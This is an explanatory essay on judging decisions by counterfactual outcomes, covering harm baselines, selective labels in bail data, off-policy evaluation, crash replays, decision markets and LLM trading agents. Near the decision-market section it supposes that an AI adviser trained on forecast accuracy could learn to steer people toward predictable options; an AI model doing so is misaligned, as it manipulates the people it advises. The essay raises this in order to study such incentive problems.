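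Records of what people chose for themselves can also help, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a man who died after taking a painkiller. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 die without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug adds very little risk. But the man chose to take the drug, and there are also records of 2,000 patients who made their own choice. Of these, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who declined it.

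According to the trial, 1.4% of patients would die without the drug, which is 28 out of 2,000. Among the patients who declined the drug, 28 died, so none of those who took it would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug must have killed them. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers so that the answer would be certain, and real data would also contain sampling error. But the example shows that something with a small average effect can still decide the outcome in a particular case.

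Some statisticians doubt that such questions always have an answer. Beckers (2025) explains in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that Judea Pearl treats the result of every case as fixed by details that nobody has recorded, so the range from 29% to 71% reflects our ignorance of them. The statistician Philip Dawid replies that often no such details exist, and that asking what would have happened is then meaningless. Beckers proposes a compromise in which, once a model includes every real factor that affects the results, the remaining variation is pure chance, and chance under one option is independent of chance under the other.

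If no such factor distinguished the cases in the experiment, the middle column of the table would be correct and the answer would be 50%. In the supplier example, a closed port is a real factor, so the model would have to include it first. Beckers acknowledges that finding all the factors is very hard in practice, except in systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

### Better or worse than what?

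Even someone who knew every potential outcome would have to choose a baseline, the alternative to compare the decision with. Suppose an AI agent orders a part from supplier A, and it arrives two days late, stopping the production line for those two days. Supplier B would have delivered on time. If the agent had ordered nothing, the line would have stopped for a week. The agent's order saved the company five days of production compared with ordering nothing, but lost it two days compared with ordering from B.

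*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a dispute over which alternative a result should be compared with. A hospital uses an AI system that is better than doctors overall at finding brain tumors, but it misses an operable one and the patient dies. The family compares this with the care of a doctor, who would probably have saved him. The hospital might say that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results that policy could have produced. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

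People can also disagree about which options were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds away from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its designers assume a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares steering into the fence with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely, while Bob compares it with a warning, because he thinks he could have steered around the vehicle in time.

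The right baseline often depends on what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues point out that failing to tip a waiter seems to harm them in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares a doctor and a passing stranger who both fail to treat a patient who then dies. The doctor did harm, because the doctor had a duty to give the standard treatment and that treatment is therefore the natural baseline. The stranger had no such duty and only failed to help.

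A company that evaluates an AI system should set the baseline before it knows the results. If it chooses the baseline afterward, it can make a late delivery look like either a success or a failure.

### Should harm count for more than benefit?

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit is the reverse. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average results between the two actions. In the experiment above, for example, rescuing 50% of cases and spoiling 30% gives the same 20-point gain as rescuing 20% and spoiling none.

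Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have lived without treatment (10% of all patients), and the first never does. An AI system that compared only survival rates would rate the drugs equally, though Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first.

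In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. One that also tries to avoid large swings in her return may reduce or cancel the investment, but it never makes the $10 trade, because it does not distinguish the market's swings from the effects of its own actions. An assistant that avoids causing harm never lowers her expected return, and it makes the trade if it is cautious enough.

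Richens and colleagues produce such behavior by subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the usual score. But an experiment may not show how large the penalty should be. If a spoiled case counts twice as much as a rescued one, the AI's option in the experiment above could score anywhere from 20 points better than the alternative (20 − 2 × 0) to 10 points worse (50 − 2 × 30). The company could therefore have perfect data on both options and still not know which to prefer.

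*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) argues that giving extra weight to deaths caused by switching can lead to absurd advice. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with either a gun that kills one time in six or one that kills one time in seven. If the two guns' results are independent, switching to the safer gun would save the player with probability 6/42 and kill him with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the advice would be to keep the deadlier gun.

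They solve this by comparing the chances of survival, 6/7 and 5/6, before applying the penalty, because the spin of a cylinder is not a fact about the player. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in patients with a different genetic condition. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand.

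Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in a courtroom. Suppose a judge can release defendants outright or require cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases and cause one in another 12%. The judge might reasonably reject bail because harm the state causes by coercion seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent as long as they rank whole sets of potential outcomes, not just the results that occur.

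Comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for latent tuberculosis. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. Koch and colleagues accept that circles can arise when the value of an option depends on which others are on offer. A company could avoid the circle by comparing the expected results of each option, but it could then no longer distinguish a harmful drug from an ineffective one.

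The definition of harm has also drawn criticism from Beckers and colleagues, who share its aim. They object that under it the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default. Beckers and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes a result below that level and an alternative would have caused a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, extends this idea to amounts of harm.

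Richens and colleagues reply that no action can be worse than itself, and that the way to detect the allergic reaction is to compare the drug with no treatment. They also offer a counterexample in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier even though the soldier would have died either way, because the definition lets us imagine a rescue attempt while assuming that the second sniper still holds fire.

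Both definitions have a practical limitation: someone reviewing an AI decision must supply the default. They also don't measure decision quality. The doctor who followed the guidelines harmed the patient but still made a good decision if nobody could have foreseen the allergy. The "interventionist" definition that Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) describe in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* is closer to decision quality. It classifies a treatment as harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on it on average, which an experiment can measure directly.

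### When the decision hides the evidence

So far, the company has had good data on both options, but in practice the decision often determines which results get recorded. A data set has selective labels if it contains results only for cases that received a certain decision.

The standard example is bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that we learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases him. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. It faced the same problem because its data came from judges' past decisions and showed new crimes only among defendants they had released.

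Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of those released fail to return. An algorithm would also release 600, but it would detain 100 of the people the judges released and release 100 whom the judges detained. In the first group, 30 people failed to return, and the algorithm would have prevented those failures. Nobody knows how many in the second group would have failed to return, because the judges detained them. The algorithm's total could be between 30 and 130, compared with the judges' 60. It does better than the judges only if fewer than 30 people in the second group would have failed to return.

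Released defendants with similar files may not show how detained defendants would have behaved, because a judge may have detained someone for a reason that is not in the file, such as a remark at the hearing about leaving town. Two defendants with identical data can therefore pose different risks, and the judge's decision may be the only evidence of the difference. If 10% of the similar released defendants failed to return, using that rate to fill the gap would make the algorithm's total 40, but this estimate could be wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies the judge's extra information as a further complication in comparing algorithms with people.

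Selective labels also completely hide the mistake of detaining somebody who would have returned to court. The record shows only a person in jail who did not flee, whereas a mistaken release is recorded as a missed court date. A judge could therefore lower the number of missed court dates simply by detaining more people.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that for detained defendants, an automated prediction can only be compared with the human decision, not with the true risk. Agreement with the judges therefore does not show that the prediction is accurate. Methods for filling in the missing results rely on assumptions that nobody can verify from the data.

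*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond courts. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes it as a general obstacle to testing AI in areas where only people make the decisions today, because the available data come from the system that the AI is supposed to improve. The problem also arises when people supervise AI. If a manager has to approve the purchasing agent's orders, the company learns how the approved orders turned out but not whether the rejected ones would have gone wrong. A manager who rejects many good orders could therefore look as careful as one who rejects only bad ones.

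### Decisions that happen only once

Bail judges make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so researchers can compare cases. But some decisions happen only once and change the world in which people later judge them. Suppose a government follows an AI system's advice to cut taxes in a recession, and the economy recovers within a year. The recovery might have happened anyway, or come sooner if the government had spent the money on roads. There is only one economy, so the government can't assign half the cases to each option, and researchers have no percentages from which to calculate even a wide range of possible outcomes.

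The government also cannot test a tax cut by canceling it a year later and comparing the results. Holland explains that such a test assumes that it does not matter when each option is tried, and that trying one does not affect the later result of the other. Neither assumption would hold here, because oil prices and foreign demand would have changed in the meantime and people would already have spent the money. Tian and Pearl likewise warn that their method assumes stable background conditions. That is reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy, where outside shocks arrive quickly and people react to one another.

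A policy can remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose an AI system warns that several banks are about to fail, the government guarantees all deposits, and no bank fails. The guarantee may have prevented a panic, or the warning may have been false. If some banks fail anyway, the government can say that more would have failed without the guarantee, and its critics can say that the guarantee was useless. Neither outcome shows whether the guarantee helped. A reviewer can still judge the decision by asking whether the warning rested on good evidence and whether the government considered other options.

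Routine decisions can have the same problem when many AI systems make them the same way. One company's agent can move an order from B to A without affecting either supplier's reliability. If thousands of companies use similar agents that all choose A for its 90% record, A may fall behind while B's trucks sit idle. The old figures would then be wrong for both suppliers. Sending a random half of the orders to B would not show what happens when everyone buys from A, because it would relieve the congestion the experiment was meant to measure.

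## How can the results of untried options be estimated?

The most reliable method is to try the option on some randomly chosen cases. When nobody can or will do that, researchers reuse old records, compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones, run simulations, or pay experts for forecasts. Most of these methods estimate averages over many cases, and only simulation is meant to estimate what would have happened in a particular case.

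### Giving AI advice at random

A court can randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees an algorithm's advice, though it can hardly release defendants at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge decided every case but saw the recommendation in only a random half of them.

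Because of selective labels, the court's records show when a signature bond was a mistake but not when cash bail was unnecessary. Randomization avoids this problem by making the two groups of defendants alike on average.

Suppose the judge handles 1,000 cases without advice and gives 750 people signature bonds, of whom 600 return to court and 150 do not. In another 1,000 cases, with advice, 730 people get signature bonds, of whom 590 return and 140 do not. With advice, the judge made ten fewer visible mistakes. But both groups should contain about the same number of people who would return if given a signature bond, and ten fewer of them got one, so ten more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The advice therefore prevented ten mistakes and caused ten others. We can work this out without knowing the total number of people who received unnecessary cash bail.

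This reasoning assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would fail if the judge told a defendant his score and this changed his behavior. The reasoning also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the others. This is harder to guarantee, because the same judge handled both groups and could have learned from the scores. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

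Their interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75% after seeing it. The recommendations did not significantly change the rate of mistakes for any of the three risks, and the estimates were fairly precise. Other trials and studies have had similar results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

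The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, but the data can still be used to calculate a limit on how well it could have done. In the 943 cases without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the court knows how they behaved. Suppose 20 of them committed a violent crime. The algorithm would have avoided those 20 mistakes but imposed cash bail unnecessarily on the other 175. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the algorithm recommended a signature bond. Even if none of those 89 would have committed a violent crime on a signature bond, the algorithm would have made 66 more mistakes than the judge (175 − 20 − 89).

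Ben-Michael and colleagues used the real outcomes and a more refined version of this calculation, and found that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes about violent crime than the judge. The algorithm was too harsh, and so was Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that they tested on the same cases. Current models are far more capable, so this result is only weak evidence about them. But the same trial can help to evaluate any later AI system, provided that researchers can find out what the system would have recommended in each case.

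The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the judge did better than the algorithm if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which did better, so the trial gives no answer for somebody who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail.

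### Reweighting old records

A company may already have the random trial it needs in its logs. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one way of choosing would have performed from data produced by another. The basic formula uses inverse propensity weights, and a propensity is the probability with which the old system picked an option:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] × *r*

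The sum runs over all *n* logged cases. In each case, *x* is the information the system had, *a* is the option it picked and *r* is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The old system picked that option with probability π₀, and the new one would pick it with probability π.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 cases. The old system sent each case to option B with probability 0.1 and to option A otherwise. It sent 100 cases to B, and 80 of them succeeded. The company wants to know what the success rate would be if it always chose B. Each B case gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each A case a weight of zero. The estimate is (80 × 10)/1,000 = 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.09.

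Much of that error comes from chance variation in how many cases went to B. If 120 cases had gone to B and 96 had succeeded, B's success rate would still be 80%, but the formula would give 0.96. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. The estimate is then (96 × 10)/(120 × 10) = 0.80, and in the original example the standard error falls to 0.04. This normalized estimate can be slightly biased in small samples, but the reduction in error usually outweighs the bias.

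The normalized estimate in this example is just B's success rate. The weights matter when the old system favored B for certain kinds of case, as in the next table.

| Type of case | Cases | Chance of going to B | Sent to B | Succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50% | 250 | 225 | 2 | 450 |
| Hard | 500 | 10% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| **All** | **1,000** | | **300** | **250** | | **700** |

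B succeeded in 250 of its 300 cases, or 83%, but five-sixths of those cases were easy. The weighted estimate is 700/1,000, or 70%, which is correct for an even mix of easy and hard cases because B succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones.

The method fails if the old system never sent hard cases to B. The plain formula would then give 450/1,000 = 45%, as if B would fail in every hard case. The normalized version would give 225/250 = 90%, as if hard cases were no harder than easy ones. The true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and nothing in the log narrows this range. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) states formally that the old system must have had some chance of picking every option the new one might pick. A purchasing agent that always orders from supplier A does not meet this requirement.

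A tiny chance meets the requirement, but the estimate may still be too imprecise to be much use. If the system sends only 1% of cases to B, each weight is 100, and the standard error in the first example rises from 0.09 to 0.28. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) warns of large errors when the old and new systems choose very differently. The problem is worse for AI agents that take many steps, because the weights multiply. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, that run gets a weight of 1,024 and can outweigh the rest of the data.

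The recorded probabilities must also match the ones actually used. If employees quietly move urgent orders from B to A, B keeps the less urgent orders, and its results will look better than they should. Weighting cannot correct for this if nobody recorded why the orders were moved.

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts each option's result from the facts of the case. The company uses the model to predict B's result in all 1,000 cases, averages the predictions, and corrects that average using the model's weighted errors on the cases that actually went to B. Suppose the model predicts a 75% success rate for B in every case of the first example. That would mean 75 successes among the 100 B cases, but there were 80. Since each B case has a weight of 10, the correction is (5 × 10)/1,000 = 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.80, again with a standard error of about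 0.04.

According to *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), which applies these methods to people's recorded preferences, the estimate is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. And if the old system never tried B, the company can't measure the model's errors on B to correct for them, so it has only the model's guess.

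### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Sometimes chance determines who makes a decision, even though the decision itself isn't randomized. Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation to deal with the missing results in their bail data. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge's records therefore show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would have detained.

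Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 75 fail to return. An algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 30 of those 100 failed to return, detaining all 100 would have left 800 people free, with 60 failures. That is the same number of detentions as the strict judge ordered, with 15 fewer failures. Every result used in this calculation is on record. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this technique contraction.

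Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that machine learning can be valuable in bail decisions, partly because judges seem to treat "noise" as if it were signal. This conclusion is more encouraging than the result from Dane County, but the two studies tested different algorithms. A well-trained prediction model could beat judges in one court even though a simple risk score does worse than a judge in another.

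Contraction can show what would happen if an algorithm detained more people than the lenient judge, but not what would happen if it released people whom even the lenient judge detained. The method also depends on the judges seeing similar defendants. If the lenient judge works weekday mornings and the strict one works Saturday nights, their caseloads may differ in ways that explain the results.

A company could use the same idea if several managers approve an AI agent's orders. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 orders to each manager. One approves 950, of which 60 arrive late, and another approves 800, of which 40 arrive late. If the first manager would approve everything that the second approves, the company can attribute the 20 extra late deliveries to the 150 extra orders, and estimate that about 13% of the orders that only the stricter manager rejects would arrive late. The estimate would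 be wrong if the managers differ in what they look for as well as in how strict they are.

### Replaying crashes in a simulator

Developers of driverless cars replay old crashes on a computer, because nobody would crash real cars at random to compare drivers. They reconstruct the crash from records, replace one of the drivers with their software and run the scene again. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a setup in which the other vehicle follows a predetermined path while the software reacts to it.

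The best-known study of this kind is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo. They put Waymo's software into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, sometimes as the car that started the crash and sometimes as the other car. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who had started it. The Verge reported that it avoided 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Overall, it avoided the crash or made it less severe in 88 of 91 simulations.

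The 52 successes are less impressive than they sound. Claims Journal notes that the software avoided those crashes by following the rules of the road. In one case, the human had run a red light and the software did not. Most law-abiding people would presumably have avoided that crash too, so the drivers who caused these crashes are a low baseline. Waymo later built a higher benchmark, one that is better at avoiding collisions than a typical driver, according to a Verge report on a later study. In June 2026, it introduced another virtual human driver, called ReD (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

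Even with a better baseline, the choice of which cases to replay remains a problem. A set of fatal crashes contains only trips on which human drivers failed. Replaying them can show how many crashes the software would have prevented (the "rescued" cases of the earlier experiment), but not how many it would cause on trips that people complete safely (the "spoiled" cases).

The replay also assumes that the simulator is realistic, and if the other driver's path is fixed, that driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the software. According to Claims Journal, Waymo's researchers acknowledged that people may also treat a driverless car differently from an ordinary one. *XMind* (2026), a paper on AI driving systems, still describes what would happen under alternative actions as difficult to estimate.

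Waymo has been fairly open about these limits. When a human operator takes over from the software, it also uses simulation to estimate what would have happened in the next few seconds without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says that future models may give different results even for such short simulations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that simulation alone is not enough to decide whether a system is ready, and that the accuracy of simulation depends on validation.

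But in the 2021 study, Waymo's employees tested Waymo's software on the simulation platform that the company also uses to train it. If that platform makes braking on a wet road look easier than it is, the software may have learned to rely on the error, and the replay would not expose it. Outside researchers have begun to build alternatives. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) provides an open set of 52 crashes reconstructed from US government reports, but it uses language models to infer how the vehicles were moving at the start, so the reconstructions are partly guesswork.

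In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two independent assessors compared reconstructed crashes with the original reports and found that they generally matched well. This comparison is a useful check on the starting scene, but it doesn't show whether the simulated cars and drivers would then behave like real ones. According to *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), it is unclear whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

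Crash records from real roads provide a check that doesn't depend on a simulator. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. This figure includes any crashes the software caused on trips a person would have completed safely. The comparison required some judgment, because the researchers had to read descriptions of minor incidents and decide which a reasonable person would have reported. The figure is an average, so it can't show whether a human would have avoided any particular crash.

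### Paying experts for forecasts

A company can also ask experts, human or AI, what each option would produce. If the forecast cannot affect the event, the company can easily reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which experts expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Rewarding honesty is harder when the company uses the forecasts to choose an option, because it can then check only the forecast for the option it chose.

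In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B. She runs a decision market, in which experts earn money by improving the current forecast for each developer, and she cancels all payments for forecasts about the developer she does not hire. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

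If he is honest, the manager hires B, and he earns nothing for his better forecast for A. If he pushes the forecast for B below 70%, she hires A and he gets paid. The false forecast costs him nothing, because nobody will learn how B would have done. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* likewise points out that manipulation costs nothing when the market is void.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can ensure that honest forecasts earn more than false ones if the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to every market in which some option has no chance of being picked. For example, if the manager is certain not to hire candidate B, a false forecast about B earns the same as an honest one.

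Their solution is to give every option some chance and divide each payment by the probability of the option the manager took. Off-policy evaluation uses the same weighting. Suppose the manager hires the better-looking developer with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. The payment before division is $1,000 times the reduction in the forecast's squared error. The table shows the expert's expected earnings if he tells the truth and if he lowers B's forecast to 69%.

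| Manager's method | Expert's forecast for B | Expected pay for A's forecast | Expected pay for B's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better-looking developer | Honest (80%) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always hires the better-looking developer | False (69%) | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Hires by a 95:5 lottery | Honest (80%) | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Hires by a 95:5 lottery | False (69%) | $10 | −$12.10 | −$2.10 |

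Under the lottery, the expert expects the same $10 for his knowledge of A no matter which developer the manager is likely to hire, so he has no reason to steer her. The false forecast for B now costs him money. But the manager must hire the developer who looks worse one time in 20, and when she does, she must multiply the payments by 20. If she cuts the chance to 1%, she must multiply them by 100, and the multiplier grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time. An expert who trades repeatedly might still mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later.

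Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that the manager can avoid the lottery if she only wants an honest recommendation from a single expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out what else she can learn from an expert whose recommendation she always follows. She should not pay the expert for accurate predictions, because that rewards recommending whatever is easiest to predict. Under a standard scoring rule, an honest expert earns an expected score of 0.25 for recommending an excellent project with four equally likely results, but a score of 1 for recommending a project that is certain to fail.

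Oesterheld and Conitzer propose paying the expert in shares of the project, so that he gains only if the manager does. If she offers shares at a range of prices, he will buy until the price exceeds what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals the value he expects from the project. They prove that she cannot reward honesty about anything more detailed, such as the probability of a particular result, without distorting the recommendation. If there are several experts, she must also stop them from betting against the project, since such bets could let them profit from its failure.

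With shares, the manager gets good advice but learns little about the missing results. She learns which option the expert thinks is best and what he expects from it, but not what he expects from the options she rejected. So the choice between a lottery and shares depends on whether she needs to compare the options' results or only to choose an option.

The same incentives could affect an AI adviser whose training rewards accurate forecasts. It might learn to steer people toward predictable options, even if nobody intended that. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring several AI predictors against one another, so that one can gain only if another loses and none benefits from influencing the choice.

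### What does it cost to try the worse option?

When one option already looks worse, choosing it at random is likely to lead to some worse results. If the purchasing agent places 10,000 orders and sends a random 10% of them to supplier B, the company can expect about 200 more late deliveries than if it always used A, and it learns B's on-time rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If it sends only 1% of orders to B, it can expect about 20 more late deliveries, but the standard error grows to 4.6 points. Either increase may be worth accepting for office supplies, but even 20 more late deliveries may be too many for a part that keeps a hospital's ventilators running.

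One way to limit the harm from randomizing is to randomize only close calls, where the agent has little reason to prefer either option. The company gives up almost nothing in those cases, and those are also the cases where better information is most likely to change its choice. But the results may not apply when one option looks much better. Another way is to randomize the advice and leave the decision to a person, as in Dane County. Nobody there got cash bail because of a coin toss alone. But when the judge would have made the same decision with or without the advice, the trial could not show what the other decision would have led to.

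Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer just because a lottery picked that developer. Software can carry out a lottery more reliably than a manager can, but the people who oversee it may still override a draw that looks dangerous, and in a hospital they should. The log will then record a 5% chance for an option that had no chance in the most serious cases, and any estimate for those cases will again depend on a model or on somebody's opinion.

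## What does an AI agent's success record say about its decisions?

An AI agent's success record can mislead because the agent was lucky, or because it made mistakes that did not change the results. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but does not reveal those mistakes. To learn about an agent's decisions from its record, a company has to know how many runs the record contains and how the agent achieved its successes.

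### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a company compares two agents, one of which would succeed in 90% of tasks and the other in 80%. If it tries each on 20 tasks, the worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about 200 runs of each agent. That rises to about 690 runs of each if the true rates are 90% and 85%, and to about 14,750 if they are 90% and 89%. These run counts assume a test at the usual 5% significance level, which would wrongly find a difference between two equally good agents 5% of the time.

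A perfect record also leaves some doubt about the failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

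That matters most when failures are rare but expensive. Suppose the purchasing agent skips a fraud check, which saves $1 on each order. On one order in 1,000, the check would have caught a false invoice for $2,000. The average result of skipping it is 0.999 × $1 − 0.001 × $2,000, or a loss of about $1 an order. Yet there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 orders will include a false invoice (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and the agent will then have a record of 500 successes and $500 saved.

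If there is one false invoice in the 500 orders, the record will show a loss of about $3 an order, which is three times the true figure. With two, it will show a loss of $7. No record of 500 orders can be close to the true figure, so the company would do better to estimate the risk from fraud statistics covering many firms.

### Luck and skill in the stock market

Trading agents, which use a language model to buy and sell shares, are a good test case because stock prices are public, so anyone can look up how a rejected stock performed. The purchasing manager has no such record of when supplier B would have delivered. Comparing the stocks an agent bought with those it rejected is fair as long as its own orders are too small to move prices.

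In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small and mid-sized models as trading agents in three periods of the US market: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and news about 56 large companies and could change its portfolio of up to ten stocks. Wang analyzed 91 runs.

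Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. One run per model therefore could not reliably rank them.

A return also depends on how much stock the agent holds. In 2022, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, and each of the six models lost less on average. These smaller losses aren't evidence of skill on their own, because on an average day the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks. Wang estimated how much of each return came from movements in the whole market and in broad types of stock, such as those of small companies. The remainder, which investors call alpha, is the part that stock picking could explain. None of the 91 runs had an alpha that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the average was −2.3%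 a year. This correction follows the same logic as adjusting a chief executive's bonus for how well other firms in the industry did.

This is a weak test for a single run because the typical margin of error (one standard error) was 7.2 percentage points a year. With that much noise, it would take about 45 years of trading to have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge of 3 points a year.

Wang therefore also scored the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by replacing the stock in each one with a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. Without skill, a run's average decision would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices. The actual average was the 54th percentile. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five in each group. Wang concludes that the decisions were no better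 than random picks. The stocks the agents sold also beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

This method removes any luck that affected a whole sector that day, but it also leaves out any skill in choosing the sector or in holding cash before a fall. The agents do not seem to have had the second skill. In 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked and 14% when it hit bottom. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42% in stocks.

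A trading record can also look too good because the test uses information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. But many headlines came out after the market closed, so the test used prices set before the news existed. With the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

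Other studies of trading agents have often left such problems unresolved. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 18 papers for six threats to their conclusions. No paper fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory of the test period, the choice of assets, trading costs, or the selection of the best settings. The sixth threat is that a strategy may work only in one kind of market. According to the review's text, four papers reported results for separate market periods, but its table lists six.

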